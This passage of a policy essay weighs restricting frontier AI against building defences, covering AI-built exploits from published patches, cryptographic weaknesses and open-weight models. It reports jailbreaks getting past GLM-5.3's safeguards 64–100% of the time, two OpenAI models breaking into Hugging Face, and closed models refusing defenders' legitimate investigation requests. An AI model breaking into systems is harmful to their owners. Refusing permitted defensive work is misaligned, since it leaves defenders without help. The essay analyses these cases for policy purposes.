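Epoch AI's June review of Mythos Preview separates finding flaws from building exploits, which are working code that uses those flaws. The model was seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) at building exploits, but its advantage at finding flaws was less clear.

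Across 21 notable organisations, the number of high and critical vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. It is unclear how much of this rise came from models getting better at finding flaws. Epoch AI points out that spending on the search rose sharply at the same time, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid to run them. The security start-up AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

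The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then produced five findings, only one of which was a real vulnerability, and it was of low severity. That is what one would expect if older models had already found most of the vulnerabilities. But curl is among the most heavily audited programs in the world, so this result is weak evidence about code that nobody has checked.

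Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in this work was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, which saves people time. The maintainers' lower ratings are evidence against the claim about severity.

If this is right, defenders could have started much of the work before April with models anyone could buy. They lacked money, attention and people to write the fixes, and Anthropic's announcement helped with the first two. The restriction mainly kept attackers from using a model much better at building exploits while this work went on.

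A round of fixes also leaves some vulnerabilities in place. In November, seven months after Mozilla's 271 fixes, OpenAI said its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). Some may be in new code, and others may have been too hard for Mythos Preview to find. A weaker open-weight model would probably miss those harder ones too, at least for a while.

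### Fixes that reveal the flaw

A fix protects users only after they install it, and by then attackers may have studied it. Anyone who can compare the old code with the new can work out what was wrong. The time between a fix's publication and its installation is called the patch gap. Few attackers used to have the skill to exploit it.

In June, Anthropic reported giving Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for Firefox and 21 for the core of Windows. The model built eight working exploits from each set. It finished all eight for Windows within 18 hours, according to SecurityWeek. Windows updates typically take seven days to reach 90% of the computers an organisation manages, and a computer that nobody restarts isn't forced to restart until day 11. Patching is slow partly because organisations often test a patch first in case it crashes their systems, and because many patches require downtime,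 according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

By October, people no longer needed a restricted model to turn published security fixes into working attacks. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI study that gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each new version of Firefox came out. The model used security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users to build working attacks on all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. A user could have had files and saved passwords stolen just by visiting a malicious page.

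Each attack took 12 to 48 hours and cost about $1,000 in computing, which excludes most of the project's cost. The researchers spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building a realistic test environment, though an attacker would pay for such preparation only once. They spent about the same amount on Google's Chrome browser and failed to break it, so the result does not extend to all well-defended software. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27, and the fix should make similar attacks harder.

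Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Suppose a fix becomes public at a random moment in the week and ships in the next update. An attacker who needs two days to build an exploit would have an average of 1.8 days to use it before the update ships, and one who needs 12 hours would have three days. With daily updates, the slower attacker would never be ready in time, and the faster one would have about three hours on average. Real exposure can last longer, because fixes often go through a test version first and users take time to install updates.

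Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, which would leave attackers only the time users take to install them. This is difficult for open-source projects, which usually develop their code in public. Closed-source software has some protection, but Anthropic's Windows result shows that a strong model can work without the source code.

Defenders sometimes have less than a day to act after a flaw is disclosed. Digital Today reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in a program called Marimo in less than ten hours.

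A head start may not help every defender. Each fix that a Glasswing partner publishes protects the people who install it quickly, but it also gives attackers a clue to the flaw in systems that haven't been updated. A defender who needs a month to install updates may be worse off after a burst of fixes than before it.

### Early warning in cryptography

A flaw that Anthropic announced on July 28 was easier for cryptographers to deal with, because nobody was relying on the affected scheme yet. The scheme, HAWK, was a proposed digital signature, a way to prove who sent a message, designed to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), researchers using Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Key strength is counted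 in powers of two, so a scheme that should take 2¹²⁸ steps to break would take 2⁶⁴, about 18 quintillion times fewer.

The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* reports that the model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, while people mostly managed the project and checked the calculations. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition on July 29, according to The Hacker News (2026). The competition exists to find such flaws before anyone depends on the winner. Researchers had eliminated earlier candidates, one of them in about an hour on a laptop.

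On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in cryptography that people already use. Each company had found them separately while testing unreleased models and had told the US government (Anthropic (2026)). They named no algorithm. They also withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell how long officials had known.

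On December 2, the National Security Agency warned of "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but in a joint statement the same day, it and two other agencies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat.

Secrecy is more useful here than for software patches, because a replacement already exists. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, and they use different mathematics that does not share the weaknesses. An organisation can switch to them without knowing what is wrong with the old algorithms, and attackers learn nothing about the flaw from the switch. Rivals do learn from the announcement that there is a flaw to find, and the companies acknowledged that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research.

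But switching takes a long time. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish several years from now, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. Rich software companies like these may manage that, while a bank or hospital with old equipment may have to wait for its suppliers. If the weaknesses affect encryption as well as signatures, switching also won't protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored.

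### Attacks after capable models spread

Criminals showed interest in open-weight models before GLM-5.3 appeared. A security consultant told Axios that people on Russian-language forums were discussing in June how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). GLM-5.3 was not much better protected. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple methods got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

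Yet on October 6, six weeks after the weights came out, Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to the model. This is only weak evidence that the danger was exaggerated, because six weeks is a short time and investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used.

On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks using AI agents since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to closed ones. The timing fits the release of GLM-5.3, but open weights cannot be the whole explanation, because some attackers used closed models and better automated tools would have helped attackers in any case.

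The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not new in kind. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. In May, Anthropic likewise advised defenders to take routine measures: installing updates sooner, requiring a second proof of identity at login, tightening default settings and keeping thorough logs. Organisations don't need a frontier model for any of this and could have started years ago.

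That is an encouraging sign of what defenders can do, but less so of how many organisations will do it. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The centre's judgement also covers only attacks that somebody noticed, so it probably misses the most skilful ones.

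### Defenders whom restrictions shut out

Restrictions can also hinder the people they are meant to help. When two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face staff asked closed US models to help investigate. Those models' guardrails blocked the requests, so Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, Axios reports. An investigator has to examine malicious code and retrace an intruder's steps, and filters can have trouble distinguishing those requests from an attacker's.

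SaferAI's tests show the same trade-off. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks it was set, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that the testers could not finish. A defender responding to a break-in would have had good reason to choose GLM-5.2, even though it is the less safe model.

Anthropic's verification programme for security teams helps companies that applied beforehand, but a company that first needs fuller access during an attack may not be able to wait for approval. Government restrictions also interrupt access, as when the June order cut defenders off from Mythos 5.

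Z.ai argued for openness partly on the grounds that restriction excludes smaller defenders. When it launched GLM-5.3, it said that maintainers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced tools too, and promised to audit selected projects and provide model access for defensive work, according to Baptista and Chen. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Z.ai had a commercial interest in saying all this. If Glasswing is a guide, fixing those vulnerabilities will be harder than finding them.

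### Biological defences

Defenders in biology need much more time than defenders in software. A software company can write a fix in two weeks and copy it to a billion devices for almost nothing. A vaccine has to go through trials, factories have to make every dose, and somebody has to give each one to a patient.

| Defence | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Withdrawing HAWK, which nobody used | 1 day |
| Getting a Windows update to 90% of an organisation's computers | 7 days |
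| Writing a fix for a serious open-source flaw | 2 weeks on average, once reported |
| Moving Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems to new cryptography | About 7 months at most, if they meet their new date |
| Developing the first widely used Covid-19 vaccine | 11 months |
| Developing the mumps vaccine in the 1960s | About 4 years |

The 11 months run from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020 to Britain's authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine that December. Even that record speed depended on years of earlier research into related coronaviruses and messenger RNA. Distribution took far longer, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

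Researchers have since tried to do more of the work in advance. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to have a vaccine ready for authorisation within 100 days of identifying a new threat, and the G7 governments endorsed that goal in 2021. In February 2025, health workers in Uganda began a vaccine trial four days after the government declared an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola. They could start so quickly because developers had already made a candidate vaccine and stored doses of it. But starting a trial does not by itself protect a population, and this approach works only for threats that somebody has anticipated.

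Screening of DNA orders can improve much faster, because part of it is software. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found that screening programs missed many dangerous proteins that AI tools had redesigned. Before publishing, they told the programs' makers in confidence and helped them produce an update. The updated programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The update protects only where companies install it, and it doesn't help at laboratories that don't screen their orders.

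Toner worried about novices making known pathogens, which governments can prepare for before any outbreak. The United States has kept a stockpile of smallpox vaccine for years. Masks, better ventilation and monitoring sewage for unusual viruses would also help against unknown pathogens. All of these take years to fund, build and install, so governments would gain more time by starting when a capability is first forecast, as Toner suggests, than from a lag of a few months between closed and open-weight models.

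## Arguments over how much to rely on restriction

Defences often take longer to build than restrictions last. Some writers on AI policy therefore want governments to make restrictions last much longer, while others want society to depend on them less.

### Lasting nonproliferation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that governments should treat advanced AI much as they treat the ingredients of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They have a separate plan for rival superpowers, based on deterrence. Their case for keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states has four premises:

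1. A model with expert skill in virology or hacking could let a small group do damage that once took a state.
2. In these fields, defence cannot keep up with attack.
3. Terrorists are less predictable than states, so governments have to limit what they can do instead of relying on threats.
4. Governments can control what such groups need, because advanced AI depends on chips, which are physical objects that few companies make.

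They conclude that governments should deny these groups chips, model weights and help from public models.

For the first premise, they cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring over 5,000. They think a similar group with step-by-step AI guidance could do far worse. For the second, they point out that an engineered pathogen could spread while researchers were still looking for a cure. They add that power and water systems can go unpatched for years or even decades, often because operators can't interrupt the service or the company that wrote the software no longer exists. They make an exception for software that gets frequent updates, such as Chrome.

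Anyone selling advanced chips would need a licence naming the buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed where they should be. A chip could also use signal delays to estimate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut down if it was in the wrong country.

Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to protect model weights from terrorists and disloyal employees, but think protecting them from superpowers is implausible. The attempt would take years and drive away Chinese researchers, who make up a double-digit percentage of research staff at most US AI companies. They think publishing weights may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because it puts them within terrorists' reach. They therefore suggest an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

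For public models, they favour refusal training, filters, identity checks and mandatory government testing. They would make developers partly liable for catastrophic misuse instead of requiring a licence for each model, because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up.

The premise about chips is the weakest. Hendrycks and colleagues support it with a correlation of over 95% between training compute and benchmark performance. That is a good reason to expect chip controls to affect who builds the best model, but not to expect them to contain a fixed level of capability. Confirming that a chip is in the right country also doesn't reveal who is renting it, and one server is enough to run GLM-5.2. Over the long run, the plan depends mostly on preventing publication.

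### The nuclear analogy

Nuclear nonproliferation appeals to policymakers because it has partly worked, even between enemies. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical weapons materials through the Nunn–Lugar programme. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that if the United States guards its advanced chips like enriched uranium, China will see that it is in its own interest to do the same.

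AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get. Plutonium and enriched uranium fit that description. Chips are the closest equivalent in AI, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of them to China, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own. AI also has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology, so controls on it disrupt more of those uses.

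The article also argues that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance, so a slightly weaker model is often a good substitute. This is a strong objection to controls meant to preserve a military or commercial lead. It is a weaker objection to controls meant to prevent terrorism, because they target a threshold: whether a model can guide a novice through making a weapon.

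Toner has a better objection for that case. She imagines a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb keeps falling. Governments could at first monitor a few mines and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to monitor everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. AI does develop this way, although nuclear technology never did.

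### Restriction as delay

Toner agrees with advocates of nonproliferation that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society cannot yet reliably stop them. But she expects controls on any given capability to grow more invasive and less effective as that capability gets cheaper. She concludes that restriction can only delay access, and that society should use the delay to build defences.

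She is open to each measure Hendrycks and colleagues propose, as long as nobody expects it to work indefinitely. She also values the current practice of keeping the best models private for months or years before open equivalents appear. In her experience, many people who call for nonproliferation actually want something similar, such as delaying open releases by a year or two. She suspects they talk about terrorists because their greater fear, that AI itself will take over, sounds less respectable. She doesn't address AI takeover in her argument, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against it.

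Her examples of how to use the time include training the operators of critical infrastructure, planning how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack, developing broad-spectrum antivirals and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers them as a sketch, since she isn't an expert in either field. Many of these measures don't involve AI, and she sees the use of the best models for defence as only one part of the strategy.

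Toner admits that this might fail. If AI advanced so fast that society faced several new kinds of attack within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she wouldn't be optimistic. Even a single threat could arrive too soon. For example, if someone found a technique that suddenly made existing open-weight models much better at hacking, there would be almost no buffer, because people would already have the weights.

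The buffer can be too short even at the current pace. Suppose a defence takes three years to build, and an open-weight model matches a dangerous capability six months after it first appears. To have the defence ready by then, governments would have to start paying for it two and a half years before any model had the capability.

A supporter of lasting nonproliferation could therefore reply that Toner shows restriction is difficult but doesn't show that the defences will be ready. That is true, but it doesn't make restriction last longer. If neither restriction nor defence works for some capability, society is in the situation described by Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis.

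### Resilience first

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, go further than Toner and urge policymakers to reject nonproliferation. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Whether a request is harmful usually depends on context that the model does not have.
2. Many organisations know how to train capable models and can afford to, so restrictions will leak.
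3. Restrictions concentrate AI in a few companies and leave society relying on a single barrier.
4. Defences at the point of attack work whichever model the attacker used, and even if the attacker used none.

They conclude that governments should strengthen the systems attackers target and help defenders adopt AI.

Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal a password. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for advertising or fraud. Spam filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the email from doing harm without restricting anyone's use of AI. They would similarly guard against biological weapons by controlling the purchase of materials. They also warn that if many products depend on the same model, one flaw can affect them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

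In a 2026 essay for the same institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedure. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. They ask supporters of restriction to say where they would stop, such as whether they would require approval for every new model or limit where AI researchers can travel.

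Kapoor and Narayanan also cite fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unexpected inputs to find flaws. Fuzzers have been far better than people at this for years, and anyone can download them, yet they became mainly a tool for defenders. The comparison works for finding flaws but less well for turning them into working attacks, where Mythos Preview made its clearest advance. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that adapting to the internet was painful too, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

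Their position on restriction has become less absolute. The 2026 essay concedes that limiting access might help in the short run by giving defenders time, but estimates that publicly available capabilities trail the frontier by a few months at most. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to stay widely available and call resilience the most neglected defence, but agree that slowing change can provide valuable time. In practice, their position is now fairly close to Toner's.

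Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to restriction. They compare this with climate policy, where 27% of funding goes to adapting to climate change and most of the rest to limiting it. They divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. A company worried about phishing could make its employees' contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to recognise suspicious emails (defence), and plant false documents on its servers so that a successful intruder steals misleading information (remedy). They also warn that society can take decades to respond to a known danger, as it did with smoking.

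The writer Derek Thompson objects that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can gain dangerous abilities that even its developers did not expect. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he thinks this can justify stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

Kapoor and Narayanan's own work contains a more awkward objection to their position. They expect AI to change the economy slowly because organisations change slowly. Hospitals and water companies will probably be slow to adopt better defences for the same reason, but an attacker, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, doesn't have to wait for any organisation to change. Project Glasswing gives this objection some force, since its partners found flaws far faster than maintainers could fix them. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the weakness of institutions is a reason to improve them, and that relying on restriction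 alone will make the damage greater when restriction fails.

### Limiting open releases

Most people gain a capability when somebody publishes a model that has it, so another argument is that governments should prevent developers from publishing models above some level of danger. Nobody can recall published weights, and the rule would have to bind only the few companies that can produce open-weight models near the frontier. It would probably lengthen the exclusivity window more than closing any slower route to the capability would.

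Proposals differ in whom they would restrict. The ban on expert-level virology models would apply to developers everywhere. In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering a narrower ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models (Amodei, 2026, *Our position on open-weights models*). That ban would do little to prevent misuse, because criminals could still download the models.

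Some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its business. Amodei, who runs the company, denied that it had ever sought one and described open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build models more powerful than America's, and he thinks that danger is the same whether or not the weights are public.

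A US ban would also face legal and practical problems. Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can help only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them. Vagle writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) that it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but that any licensing system should protect speech regardless.

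Supporters of open weights argue that open models help with defence, research and competition. Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2, an open model, when closed models refused to help them investigate a break-in. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if only a few companies have the best models, only those companies' employees have the deep access that safety research needs. Bernardi and colleagues list wider participation in decisions about AI and less concentrated markets among the benefits of open models. They also note that people have used open models to make sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent.

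Others are mainly concerned about China. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority so that it doesn't leave open-weight development to Chinese companies. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for American companies that publish weights.

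These are good arguments against a general ban, or any ban that applies only to American developers. They are weaker against a narrow limit on biology capabilities, because most users of open models don't need expert help with viruses. A narrow limit on hacking capabilities is harder to design, because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers.

### An agreement between the United States and China

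American law can't stop the publication of the most capable open-weight models, because most of them are Chinese. The Chinese government could stop it, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026), but apparently did not consider models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Openness benefits China by making Chinese technology part of other countries' products, helping start-ups attract investors and staff, and undercutting American companies with cheap models. Developers short of chips can also let users run the models on their own hardware.

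Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the Chinese government's mind, because it already monitors its citizens' internet use closely. He thinks a growing cyber threat to Chinese interests might. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for openness and for "security and controllability" in the same speech, which Webster takes as a sign that the government hasn't decided how to balance them.

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI. Their September 2026 summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold further talks in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). In November, the two presidents reportedly agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump,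 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) mentions a broader agreement on safety but gives little detail. None of these reported commitments limits the publication of model weights.

An agreement not to publish certain models would be easier to check than most arms agreements, because publication is visible almost immediately. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary pause in AI development because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. That objection does not apply here, since neither side could publish a model in secret. But a breach could not be reversed by the time anyone noticed it, and a developer in a third country could also publish a similar model.

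The leading American companies already keep their best models closed, so China would be giving up more than the United States and might want something in return, such as access to chips. But the United States tightened its chip controls just before the November meeting.

### Disagreements about facts

The camps measure how long exclusivity lasts in different ways, so both estimates can be right. Kapoor and Narayanan's "few months" is the time until similar capabilities become publicly available, while Toner's "couple of years" is the time until they run on a gaming chip. The first estimate matters more for a criminal who can rent a server, and the second for someone who wants to avoid dealing with any provider.

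The two sides also have different defenders in mind when they discuss how quickly society can adapt. Browser makers and large technology companies can update their software within days, which supports the optimistic view. Hendrycks and colleagues are thinking of water plants running software that nobody maintains. The first group will probably adapt well before the second.

The two sides are closer in principle than they appear, because both think the case for restriction depends partly on whether a technology favours attackers or defenders. Hendrycks and colleagues would let a dual-use technology spread widely if it favours defenders, and restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting AI's hacking abilities because they think these tend to favour defenders, but they accept that a change in that balance would matter. Better evidence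 about which side AI's hacking abilities favour could therefore reduce the disagreement.

In biology, the two sides disagree partly because they are discussing different defences. Vaccines lag behind new pathogens, as Hendrycks and colleagues say, but screening DNA orders can stop some attackers before they obtain a pathogen.

### Disagreements about values

Evidence can't settle how much surveillance is acceptable. Hendrycks and colleagues want to track every advanced chip and relax laws that limit background checks on AI company staff. Toner thinks that seriously enforcing long-term nonproliferation would fail and would also damage freedom. Two people might agree that a monitoring system would cut the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic from 2% to 1% and still disagree about whether to accept the system, especially if it had to be permanent.

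Hendrycks and colleagues see a benefit in fewer organisations having dangerous models, because terrorists then have fewer places to get one. But Narayanan and Kapoor think it is dangerous in itself for a few companies and officials to control the most powerful AI. They also invoke the principle from liberal political thought that the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

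This dispute depends partly on what people expect AI to become. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that limiting the spread of powerful models might make a superintelligence easier to control. But they doubt that anyone can estimate such risks well enough to settle the dispute by weighing harms against benefits.

### Measures that several camps accept

| Measure | Hendrycks and colleagues | Toner | Kapoor and Narayanan |
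|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | For | For | For |
| Testing models for dangerous capabilities | For, and mandatory | For, to forecast threats | Open to voluntary testing before release |
| Giving defenders access to strong models | For, after identity checks | For | For, but not enough alone |
| Export controls on chips | For, with every chip tracked | Useful for frontier targets | A modest step, but weak against the spread of dangerous capabilities |
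| Limiting open releases | Ban the most dangerous | Delay them for a limited time | Generally against |

Bernardi and colleagues would add staged releases and a system for reporting AI incidents. Screening, testing and access for defenders have the broadest support, partly because they are useful however long the restrictions last.

Agreement has led to little action, however. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a US president can restrict a few AI companies with a single order, while resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies. Resilience also depends on schools, hospitals and utilities to do much of the work, whereas a restriction mainly burdens the companies that build the models. Governments therefore have a political reason to choose restriction even when they expect it to last only a few months.
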